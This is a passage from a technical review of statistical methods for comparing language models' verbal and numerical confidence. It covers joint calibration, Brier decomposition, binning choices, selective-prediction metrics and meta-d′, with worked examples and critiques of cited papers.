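Like rank correlation and AUROC, averaging the stated numbers for each word doesn't require assigning values to the words. In the example, the averages are 85 for "almost certain", 90 for "likely" and 93 for "about even". They rise as the words express less confidence, which shows the reversal between the formats.

A coarser approach sorts the expressions into two groups, strengtheners such as "certainly" and weakeners such as "might", and compares them with correctness. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, use *Yule's Y* for this, a measure of association from 1912. Let *a* be the number of right answers with a strengthener, *b* wrong answers with a strengthener, *c* right answers with a weakener and *d* wrong answers with a weakener. Then

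$$Y=\frac{\sqrt{ad}-\sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad}+\sqrt{bc}}$$

It is 1 if strengtheners appear only on right answers and weakeners only on wrong ones, 0 if there is no association, and −1 if the use is exactly backwards. (The formula as printed by Ulmer and colleagues multiplies the right and wrong counts of the same kind of expression, which gives zero divided by zero in the perfect case. The version above is the standard one and fits their description.)

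*Y* doesn't depend on how common right answers are, because doubling all the counts for right answers leaves it unchanged. This is an advantage over ECE when data sets differ in difficulty. But we still have to judge which words are strengtheners and which are weakeners, and that choice affects *Y*. In the ten-question example, *Y* is 0.38 if "likely" counts as a strengthener, 0.27 if it counts as a weakener and 0.42 if we leave it out.

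Small counts can also produce a perfect score too easily. If a model uses a strengthener only once, on a right answer, and uses weakeners on 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, then *b* is zero and *Y* is 1. Reports of *Y* should therefore include the four counts.

Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while varying the imagined relationship between speaker and listener, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator. *Y* and the ECE of the numerical confidences both varied drastically between settings. In some settings the models stated confidence in words, in others as numbers, and in others in both forms or not at all. A mapping from words to numbers fitted under one prompt may therefore fail under another, even on the same questions.

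## Separate and joint calibration curves

A *calibration curve* plots the accuracy of the answers at each confidence reading. If a format is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Researchers usually compare two formats by drawing a curve for each or comparing their ECEs. For example, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* subtracts the ECE of token scores from the ECE of stated confidence.

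In the ten-question example, suppose "almost certain", "likely" and "about even" stand for 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the same three values as the numeric confidences.

| Reading | Right answers, numbers | Right answers, words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The two formats have identical calibration curves, each with an ECE of 0.29. But the rank correlation between their confidence values is −0.61, and no question gets the same value in both formats.

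The curves don't show this because each point records only how many answers at a given reading are right, not which ones. We could shuffle the number format's readings among the six right answers, and separately among the four wrong ones, without moving any point on its curve or changing its ECE or AUROC.

### Accuracy at each combination of readings

To see the disagreement, we have to look at both readings of each answer together. *Joint calibration* concerns the probability that an answer is right given both. If *X* and *Y* are the two readings and *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, that probability is

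$$q(x,y)=P(R=1\mid X=x,\;Y=y)$$

For the ten questions, the estimates form a grid:

| Number | "Almost certain" (0.95) | "Likely" (0.90) | "About even" (0.80) | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | none | 2 of 2 right | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| 90 | 2 of 2 | none | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 80 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | none | 1 of 3 |
| All numbers | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 10 |

The separate curves use only the last row and the last column. Inside the grid, all answers with a stated 95 are correct if the word is "likely", but only half are correct if it is "about even". Among answers marked "almost certain", accuracy likewise varies with the stated number. Each format seems to contain information that the other lacks.

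Ten questions can illustrate this but are too few to establish it. Suppose the words carried no information beyond the numbers, so that any of the four answers at 95 was equally likely to be the wrong one. The wrong answer would then be one of the two marked "about even" half the time. Similarly, the wrong answer at 90 would be the one marked "about even" a third of the time, and the right answer at 80 would be one of the two marked "almost certain" two thirds of the time. The probability of all three is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1/9. Given how many answers were right at each number, no other arrangement would be stronger evidence that the words add information, so the lowest possible *p*-value here is 0.11.

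### Where two formats differ, at most one is calibrated

Joint calibration is a much stricter requirement than separate calibration. Suppose the number format is calibrated even when we take the words into account. Then *q*(*x*, *y*) = *x* for every combination that occurs. If the word format is also calibrated given both readings, then *q*(*x*, *y*) = *y*. But the answers in one cell have only one accuracy, so

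$$x=q(x,y)=y$$

The two formats must therefore give the same confidence on every question. If a model gives a group of answers a numeric confidence of 95% and a word that corresponds to 80%, those answers can't be right both 95% and 80% of the time.

The idea comes from research on forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed checking whether each expert is calibrated given the predictions of the others. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes this test no matter what the others predict. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, extended the test to other kinds of forecast. For outcomes with two values, such as right and wrong, they proved that their definition of cross-calibration amounts to the condition above, *q* = *x*.

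Separate calibration is a weak test because a forecaster can pass it without knowing much. *Calibeating* (2022) notes that a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small. In an example from the paper, it rains every other day. One forecaster gives 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, though their forecasts differ by 50 percentage points each day. If we group the days by the pair of forecasts, only the first forecaster is still calibrated.

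Sometimes neither format is. In the following invented case, each format gives only 0.75 or 0.25:

| Number | Word | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 0% |

Answers with a number of 0.75 are right 75% of the time, and those with 0.25 are right 25% of the time. The words, taken separately, are calibrated too. But neither reading matches the accuracy in any row, even where the two formats agree. Equal readings are necessary for joint calibration but not sufficient.

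The derivation also assumes that both readings concern the same event. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a single response is right and the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of its possible responses that would be right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of samples, and we look at one of the correct responses. The ideal confidence in that response is 1, while the ideal estimate of the model's expected accuracy is 0.7. The two readings differ by 0.3 without contradicting each other.

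This complication isn't rare. Among questions on which a sampled response was wrong, Yang and colleagues found expected accuracies across the whole range from 0 to 1. Scoring both formats against the correctness label of the same answer gives them the same target, but it penalizes a format that estimates the model's accuracy on the question. In the example, a format that gives exactly 0.7 still has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, when we score it against single responses.

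### Why averaging calibrated readings spoils the calibration

Averaging two formats that are each calibrated but differ can produce a miscalibrated confidence. In the invented case above, answers are always right when both formats give 0.75 and always wrong when both give 0.25. The average is still 0.75 or 0.25 for these answers, so it is too cautious at both ends. Its ECE is 0.125, although each format had an ECE of zero.

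Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that this always happens. Any weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is uncalibrated, unless all the weight is on one of them. For two formats with equal weights, a short proof uses covariances. If *X* is calibrated, its covariance with correctness equals its own variance, and the same holds for *Y*. For the average *A* = (*X* + *Y*)/2, it follows that

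$$\text{Cov}(R,A)-\text{Var}(A)=\tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{Var}(X-Y)$$

If *A* were calibrated, the left side would be zero, so the difference between the formats would be constant. Since each format's readings average to the overall accuracy, that constant would be zero and the formats would give identical readings. If they differ, the left side is positive, so accuracy rises faster than the average reading. Intuitively, if each format reflects some separate evidence for an answer, the two together should justify more confidence than either alone, but their average can never exceed the higher of the two.

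Ranjan and Gneiting therefore recalibrate the average, using a curve based on the beta distribution. But language models' stated confidence tends to be too high to begin with. *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work by Hora showing that averaging may improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident, because the underconfidence it introduces offsets some of their overconfidence.

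Combining the two formats needn't improve calibration. On the ten questions, averaging each numerical confidence with the value assigned to its confidence word raises the ECE from 0.29 to 0.35. Yet the average separates right answers from wrong ones far better than either format does alone, so it is useful but needs recalibrating. All four answers at 0.925 are right, two of the four at 0.875 are right, and both at 0.85 are wrong.

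### Testing whether the second format adds information

An efficient test uses only the questions on which the formats differ. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein developed it for competing statistical models in their paper *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). Here, we would collect the questions on which numerical confidence exceeds verbal confidence by, say, at least 10 points. The two formats' averages for this group must also differ by at least 10 points, so the group's accuracy must be at least 5 points away from one of them. With enough answers, we will be able to show that at least one format is wrong for this group. We would then do the same for a second group, the questions on which verbal confidence is higher.

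If both formats are overconfident, the test will reject both and we learn little about how they differ, so it is better to recalibrate each format separately first. In the ten-question example, the recalibrated values are 0.75, 0.67 and 0.33 for both the numbers and the words. The number is higher than the word on Q1, Q2, Q3, Q7 and Q8, where the numbers average 0.73 and the words 0.47. Accuracy on these five questions is 0.60, halfway between the two averages, so the numbers are too high there and the words too low.

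Roth and colleagues then correct the rejected forecast. They shift its readings in the group until their average matches the accuracy there, which lowers the forecast's squared error, and repeat this until the two forecasts nearly agree in almost every case. They stress that forecasts that agree can still be wrong. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) mentions an extension in which the forecasts must also lead to the same decisions.

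One can sort the answers into a coarse grid by dividing each format's confidence scale into two or three levels with similar numbers of answers, then draw the numeric format's calibration curve separately for each level of verbal confidence. Strähl and Ziegel suggest conditional curves of this kind. If verbal confidence adds no information beyond the numbers, the curves should coincide apart from noise.

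With finer scales, a regression can smooth over the cells. The usual choice is a logistic regression of correctness on both readings:

$$\log\frac{P(R=1)}{P(R=0)}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log\frac{x}{1-x}+\beta_2\log\frac{y}{1-y}$$

If the first format is calibrated given both readings, β₁ is 1 and the other two coefficients are 0. A nonzero β₂ suggests that the second format adds information. Each confidence word can have its own coefficient, so the words do not need to be mapped to probabilities. Readings of exactly 0 or 1 need a small adjustment because their log odds are infinite.

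The main danger is a poor fit for the first format. If the regression can't represent how accuracy varies with the first reading, a second reading that correlates with the first may seem informative only because it compensates for the poor fit. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reduces this risk by recalibrating stated confidence on a separate set of questions with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. It then adds the result to a regression that already contains the recalibrated token-based score and other predictors. But that regression predicts whether the language model declines to answer. A format can help predict what a model will do without helping to predict whether it is right, so our question requires the same regression with correctness as the outcome.

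Adding a predictor never makes the best fit worse on the data used for fitting. The decisive test is therefore on held-out questions. One fits a model with the first format alone and another with both, then compares their *Brier scores* on new questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-R_i)^2$$

The comparison needs a confidence interval, which a paired bootstrap provides by resampling the test questions with replacement and scoring both models on each resample. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* uses 10,000 resamples for its comparisons.

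The test should check whether each format adds information to the other. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) calculates confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the possible digits, rather than only from the number it wrote. The share of readings at the five most common values fell from 92% to 1%, and AUROC was 4.7 percentage points higher than for token scores. The paper concludes that the digits carry information beyond token scores. This follows if accuracy rises steadily with the token score, because a format that adds nothing to such a score can't rank answers better than the score does. Testing whether token scores also add information to the digits requires a joint model that includes both.

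### How many questions a joint comparison needs

Comparing accuracy between two cells of a joint calibration curve can take many questions. Near 50% accuracy, a study needs about 390 answers in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference at the 5% significance level. For a 20-point difference, about 100 per cell are enough. Some combinations of confidence values are rare because stated confidence clusters on a few values. If a cell contains 2% of the answers, getting 390 into it takes about 19,500 questions.

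Strähl and Ziegel show that a fine grid can perform badly. They simulated Feinberg and Stewart's test with five levels per forecaster, which makes 25 combinations. One forecaster knew the true probability of every outcome, so it should have passed.

| Observations | Share of simulations in which the forecaster passed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 85% |
| 5,000,000 | 99% |

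These numbers are so high mainly because the test doesn't allow for chance. The forecaster passes only if the observed frequency falls inside the predicted interval for every combination that occurs, so one rare combination can cause a failure. A study of confidence formats shouldn't use this rule. Such a study needs far less data if it allows for sampling error in each combination or pools the evidence.

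The test on questions where the formats differ pools the data well. If the two formats' average confidences are 10 points apart, about 385 answers in the group give a margin of error of 5 points or less. Roth and colleagues prove that the amount of data their procedure needs doesn't depend on how complicated the two forecasts are.

For the regression, a standard approximation gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the second format's contribution:

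$$n\approx\frac{7.85}{p(1-p)\,\beta^2\,(1-r^2)}$$

Here *p* is the overall accuracy, *r* is the correlation between the two readings, and β is the change in the log odds of a correct answer when the second reading rises by one standard deviation. Suppose accuracy is 60%, and among answers with the same first reading, it rises to 66% when the second reading is one standard deviation higher. The study then needs about 630 questions if the readings correlate at 0.5, and about 2,500 if they correlate at 0.9, because highly correlated readings seldom differ enough to show which is right.

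### The Murphy decomposition

Even without a joint analysis, splitting the Brier score shows more than ECE does. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided it into three parts. If *n*<sub>k</sub> answers share the reading *x*<sub>k</sub> and have an accuracy of *a*<sub>k</sub>, and the overall accuracy is *a*, then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(x_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

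*Reliability* is the squared distance of the calibration curve from the diagonal, so lower is better. This is different from the reliability of repeated readings. *Resolution* is how much accuracy varies between readings, so higher is better. *Uncertainty* depends only on how many answers are right, so it is the same for every format on the same answers.

In the example, the number format's Brier score is 0.098 − 0.032 + 0.240 = 0.306. The word format has the same three parts, since they all come from the separate curve. If we use the cells of the joint grid as the groups, resolution rises from 0.032 to 0.140. Most of that rise could be noise, because splitting groups can never lower resolution on the same data, and with one answer per cell, resolution would reach its maximum of 0.240 whatever the readings were.

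Ghosh and colleagues applied the decomposition to their 842 questions for three signals: stated confidence, sampling agreement and their classifier on the models' internal activations.

| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
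| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE of the three formats and sampling agreement the highest, but sampling agreement has the best Brier score and stated confidence the worst. Sampling agreement is 0.006 worse than stated confidence on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution. Giving every answer a confidence of 28%, the overall accuracy, would produce a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improves on this by 15% and sampling agreement by 28%.

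The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and question set. In nine of those combinations, the recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.50, which helped keep its ECE low.

The difference in resolution also matters for joint calibration because it is evidence that sampling agreement adds information about correctness to stated confidence. If stated confidence already contained all the information about correctness that sampling agreement provides, sampling agreement couldn't have the higher resolution. The difference doesn't show whether stated confidence adds anything to sampling agreement.

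The twofold gap may understate the difference between the signals. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each signal within each combination, so part of each signal's resolution comes from differences in difficulty between combinations. That part is the same for all the signals, and subtracting it from 0.064 and 0.032 would leave a ratio above two.

The two readings also differed on individual questions. Stated confidence minus sampling agreement averaged −0.006, so the averages agree almost perfectly, but the standard deviation of the difference was 0.114. Because the readings differ this much, at most one of them can be calibrated when questions are grouped by both readings.

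### Bins and estimators when few values occur

The table above also shows how much ECE can depend on the number of bins. With 15 bins, stated confidence looks better calibrated than the classifier on activations, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.050. With 10 bins, the two are practically tied.

When a format uses only a few confidence values, the ECE can depend on which bin a boundary value goes in. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.90 and are all right, and the other half have 0.95 and are right 75% of the time. Guo and colleagues' rule puts 0.90 in the bin below the one containing 0.95, so the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20 and the ECE is 0.15. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* puts boundary values in the upper bin. All the answers then share one bin, with an average confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 0.875. The ECE falls to 0.05 because the underconfidence at 0.90 cancels half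 of the overconfidence at 0.95.

Dai and Wang measured the effect of binning on real replies to MMLU questions. For GPT-5.2 on the 0–100 scale, ECE was 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. They describe the change from 10 to 20 bins as about 13%, but the increase in these figures is 24%. They also compared equal-width bins with *equal-mass* bins, which each hold the same number of answers.

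| Model and scale | ECE, equal-width | ECE, equal-mass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

Dai and Wang report that the 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, and conclude that the number of bins doesn't drive their result. But most of the apparent gain in calibration depends on the type of bin. The shorter scale lowers GPT-5.2's ECE by 0.028 with equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 with equal-mass bins. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the same change in bins shrinks the improvement from 0.033 to 0.003.

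Equal-mass bins also have a problem. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 in about 41% of its replies on these questions. Each of ten equal-mass bins should hold a tenth of the answers, so these identical replies must be split among several bins or the bins will be unequal in size.

For a format with few values, it is simpler to make each value its own group and report the number of answers in it. Rare values then form small groups, which can show large gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. If answers at 0.80 are right 80% of the time in the long run, a group of ten will still show an average gap of about 10 percentage points, and a group of 100 a gap of about 3. These chance gaps inflate ECE, and more so for a format whose readings spread over many groups. Merging rare values helps, provided the researcher chooses the merging rule before seeing the results and applies it to both formats.

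Other estimators avoid fixed bins. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tries three of them:

- A kernel estimate takes the accuracy at each reading from a weighted average of nearby answers.
- A smoothed version of ECE also smooths the distribution of the readings.
- The KS estimator sorts the answers by confidence, keeps a running total of confidence minus correctness, and divides the largest absolute total by the number of answers.

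KS needs a rule for ties, since the running total depends on the order of answers with the same confidence. On the ten questions, KS is 0.290 if the wrong answer at 95 comes after the three right ones, and 0.305 if it comes before them.

These choices made little difference in that study. Replacing 10-bin ECE with another estimator changed the gap between stated confidence and token scores by 0.027 or less on average, and changed which format was better in only one case. The effect was small because the gaps averaged about 0.30 when the token score was read after the bare question. A shift of 0.03 would matter much more for Ghosh and colleagues' signals, whose ECEs differ by less than 0.04. The Brier score needs no bins, so it is a safer first comparison when one format uses three values and the other uses hundreds.

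## Selective prediction and decisions to answer or pass

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off. For this use, two formats agree if the system answers the same questions with either one. Two formats can have the same calibration curve and still lead the system to answer different questions.

### Accuracy at each level of coverage

Each cut-off gives a coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and an error rate among those answers, the *selective risk*. Let *g*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the system answers question *i* and 0 if it withholds the answer, and let *R*<sub>i</sub> be 1 for a right answer. The definitions in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) then come to

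$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_i g_i(1-R_i)}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Lowering the cut-off step by step traces a curve of risk against coverage. Some researchers plot accuracy instead of risk, or the share of rejected questions instead of coverage, but the information is the same.

In the ten-question example, each format has three values and therefore three possible cut-offs.

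| Coverage | Kept by the numbers | Kept by the words | Accuracy in both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Q1, Q2, Q3, Q7 | Q4, Q5, Q6, Q10 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 70% | Q1–Q5, Q7, Q8 | Q2–Q6, Q9, Q10 | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| 100% | all | all | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The curves are identical, and both formats have an AUROC of 0.69, but at 40% coverage the two formats answer none of the same questions. Shuffling the scores among the right answers, or among the wrong ones, changes which answers a system keeps but not how many of them are right. It also leaves calibration curves unchanged.

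### Agreement between decisions

The simplest measure of agreement is the overlap *w*, the share of one format's kept questions that the other format also keeps. It needs a baseline, because two unrelated formats that both keep 90% of questions will share 90% of them. *Cohen's kappa* supplies one. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions on which the two decisions match and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, then

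$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

When both formats have the same coverage *c*, this simplifies to

$$\kappa=\frac{w-c}{1-c}$$

Kappa is 1 if the formats keep the same questions and 0 if they overlap as much as expected by chance. At 40% coverage the overlap in the example is 0, so kappa is −0.4/0.6, or −0.67. At 70% the formats share four of their seven questions, and kappa is −0.43. Each value is the lowest possible at its coverage, since the overlap at 40% can't be below 0 and, at 70%, two sets of seven questions out of ten must share at least four.

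Measured agreement between two formats on which questions to answer can depend on whether their coverage is matched. In the data from the earlier comparison of distances, a cut-off of 80 keeps all ten questions when applied to the numbers and five when applied to the sampling agreements, which gives a kappa of 0. If the top four questions under each format are kept instead, three are the same (Q1, Q2 and Q7) and kappa is 0.58. The common cut-off mostly measured the difference in level between the formats, which a user could remove by choosing a separate cut-off for each.

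Ties can make it impossible to match coverage exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of Dai and Wang's questions, so no cut-off on its numbers gives a coverage between zero and 68.4%. One can match the other format to a coverage that the format with ties allows, or choose at random among the tied answers and average kappa over many draws.

Low overlap can be useful. At 70% coverage, both formats keep Q2 to Q5, and all four answers are right. A system that answers only when confidence in both formats is above the cut-offs would have 100% accuracy at 40% coverage, compared with 75% for either format alone at the same coverage. Ten questions are too few to establish such a gain, but the same check can be run on larger data sets.

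### Areas under the curves

Papers usually reduce each curve to one number. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, so higher is better.

When the answers are the same, a confidence score with a higher AUROC tends to have a lower area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) held each model's answers fixed, changed only the confidence score, and found this general pattern in all nine combinations of model and data set.

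AURC doesn't match AUROC exactly, because it gives extra weight to errors made with high confidence. Suppose a model gets eight of ten answers right. Ranked by confidence, the two wrong answers come first and last in one format, and fifth and sixth in another. Both formats have an AUROC of 0.5, but AURC is 0.30 for the first and 0.15 for the second. The first format's AURC is higher because its top-ranked error counts at every level of coverage, and at the lowest level it is the only answer left.

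Comparing methods at a fixed rejection rate can change which one looks better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) studied confidence in a model's calls to external software. When the system rejected 30% of the calls, an entropy-based score overtook a plain token score, a change that AUROC didn't show. On one of the harder sets, rejecting the 30% of calls with the least confidence, according to a token score adapted to the task, raised accuracy from 79% to 86%.

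*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) considers AURC's weighting of confident errors excessive. It replaces selective risk with the share of *all* questions that the system both answers and gets wrong. The area under that curve, AUGRC, follows from AUROC and accuracy:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here *a* is the accuracy over all questions. In the ten-question example, AUGRC is 0.155 for both formats. When two formats score the same answers, *a* is the same for both, so AUGRC always ranks the formats in the same order as AUROC. Like AUROC, it does not reflect which questions each format keeps.

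All these areas also depend on how many answers are right, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes for AURC. The effect is large in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), which trained the small model Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers had been right. Training raised AUROC from 0.554 to 0.774 but improved AURC only from 0.377 to 0.309. It also lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the AURC of random confidence, which equals the error rate, rose from 0.428 to 0.503. Stated confidence improved on that baseline by 0.05 before training and by 0.19 after.

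### Testing a difference between two AUROCs

Two formats applied to the same questions have correlated AUROCs, so a test of their difference must take the pairing into account. The usual choice is a test that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988. For each right answer, one computes *V*, the share of wrong answers it outranks, with ties counting half. For each wrong answer, one computes *W*, the share of right answers that outrank it. The average of either is the AUROC. With *m* right answers, *k* wrong ones and formats *X* and *Y*, the variance of the difference is approximately

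$$\text{Var}(A_X-A_Y)\approx\frac{s^2(V^X-V^Y)}{m}+\frac{s^2(W^X-W^Y)}{k}$$

where *s*² is the sample variance of the differences. In the example, Q1 outranks 87.5% of the wrong answers in the number format and 25% in the word format, so its difference is 0.625. Doing this for all ten questions gives a standard error of 0.34. The difference of zero between the two AUROCs therefore has a 95% interval from −0.68 to 0.68, and ten questions reveal almost nothing about which format discriminates better.

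Treating the two AUROCs as independent would give a standard error of 0.26 for their difference. Accounting for the pairing usually reduces the standard error because most formats rank answers somewhat alike, but it increases it here because these two formats tend to rank answers in opposite orders.

The paired bootstrap used for Brier scores does the same job with less algebra, and it also works for AURC, AUARC and kappa.

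Each bootstrap resample has to use the same readings and labels as the published scores. For the trained Gemma model, Cacioli reports a bootstrap difference of 0.168 with an interval from 0.132 to 0.203. The two published AUROCs differ by 0.220, which is outside that interval, so the bootstrap probably used a different set of questions or labels. DeLong's test also assumes that the correctness labels are the same before and after training, but training changed some of the answers and therefore their labels.

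Neither test measures agreement between the formats. On a million questions with the same pattern as the example, the difference would still be zero, with a tiny standard error, even though the formats would keep different questions.

### Interpolation between cut-offs

A format with few distinct confidence values gives few measured points on the accuracy-rejection curve, so the area under the curve (AUARC) depends on how the points are joined. The ten questions give accuracies of 60%, 71% and 75% at rejection rates of 0, 30% and 60%. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the system rejects everything. Joining the points with straight lines gives an AUARC of 0.77. Stepwise interpolation, which holds accuracy constant until the next point, gives 0.69.

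Most of that gap comes from the last stretch of the curve. The four answers at 95 are tied, so rejecting only some of them means choosing at random, which would leave expected accuracy at 75%. The straight line instead climbs from 75% to 100%. A format that gives every answer the same confidence benefits most from this. Its line runs from 60% to 100%, for an AUARC of 0.80, which is higher than the AUARC from the model's actual numbers.

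*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* shows the effect on real data by comparing five confidence scores from Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks.

| Confidence score | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 1st to 5th |
| Stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 | 2nd to 4th |
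| Stated number, two best guesses requested | 0.757 | 0.731 | 3rd to 2nd |
| Average of several stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 | 4th to 1st |
| Token score | 0.723 | 0.723 | 5th to 3rd |

Switching from linear to stepwise interpolation makes no difference to the token score, which takes many values. Sampling agreement, which can take only a few values with four samples, falls from first place to last. Random confidence had a stepwise AUARC of 0.652, which suggests an average accuracy of about 65%. A constant confidence would then score about 0.83 with linear interpolation, higher than all five methods. This is a strong argument for stepwise interpolation, which the paper recommends.

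*CUSP* (2026) instead rejects answers one at a time and stops when one is left. This avoids the artificial endpoint, but tied answers need an order. On the ten questions, that formula gives 0.73 if the wrong answers in each tie are rejected first and 0.54 if the right ones are. With a coarse format, the order of the rows in a data file could therefore determine the result.

Having few cut-offs can also force users to reject more answers to reach a required accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B's stated numbers took only eight values. One cut-off rejected 23.6% of the answers and left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next rejected 39.7% and left 98.7%, so a user who required 98% would have to use the second. Confidence computed from the probabilities of the digits had hundreds of values and reached 98% after rejecting 28.1%. Coverage at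 98% accuracy therefore differed by 11.6 percentage points between the two readings, even though their average rank correlation over the four tasks was 0.89.

But the size of that difference depends on the target. Based on the published counts, the first cut-off kept about 664 answers, 14 of them wrong. If only 13 had been wrong, the stated numbers would have met the 98% target at that cut-off and rejected fewer answers than the digit probabilities did.

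### Scale length and meta-d′

Dai and Wang tested whether a shorter scale makes stated confidence more informative. They asked six models, plus Llama-3-8B as a check, to state their confidence as an integer on scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100. Their main measure was the ratio meta-d′/d′, where higher is better.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
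| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, and its advantage over 0–100 was always statistically significant. The advantage stayed the same for the two models that Dai and Wang retested at higher sampling temperatures. They recommend 0–20 as an alternative to the usual scale.

The ratio comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a faint tone was present. The theory assumes that each trial produces an internal signal, drawn from one bell curve if the tone was there and from another if it wasn't. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is *d′*:

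$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is how often the observer answers "present" when the tone is there, *F* is how often the observer gives that answer when it isn't, and *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Rating confidence adds a second task, which is to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones. How well an observer can do this depends on *d′*, because someone who is guessing can't know which guesses were lucky. *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) therefore introduced *meta-d′*, the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A *meta-d′/d′* ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means that they lose 30% of it.

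#### The printed formula

The formula in Dai and Wang's paper is not meta-d′. They count confidence above a threshold as high, take the share of right answers with high confidence (*H*<sub>2</sub>) and the share of wrong answers with high confidence (*F*<sub>2</sub>), and set

$$\text{meta-}d'=z(H_2)-z(F_2)$$

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call this expression "type 2 *d′*" and warn against using it. It assumes that the signals behind right answers and those behind wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with equal spread. In *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, Maniscalco and Lau (2014) explain that this can't hold if the signals in the original task follow bell curves. Meta-d′ has no such closed formula, so estimating it requires fitting the two-choice model to the ratings.

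In an example from the same chapter, an ideal observer with a *d′* of 2 gives high confidence on 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. Its meta-d′ is 2 by definition, so the ratio of meta-d′ to *d′* is 1. The printed formula gives about 1.3 instead of 2, which makes the ratio 0.65.

The result also changes with how readily the observer reports high confidence. The printed formula gives 1.12 if this ideal observer reports high confidence on 76% of trials and 1.42 if it does so on 31%, although the observer has the same information in both cases.

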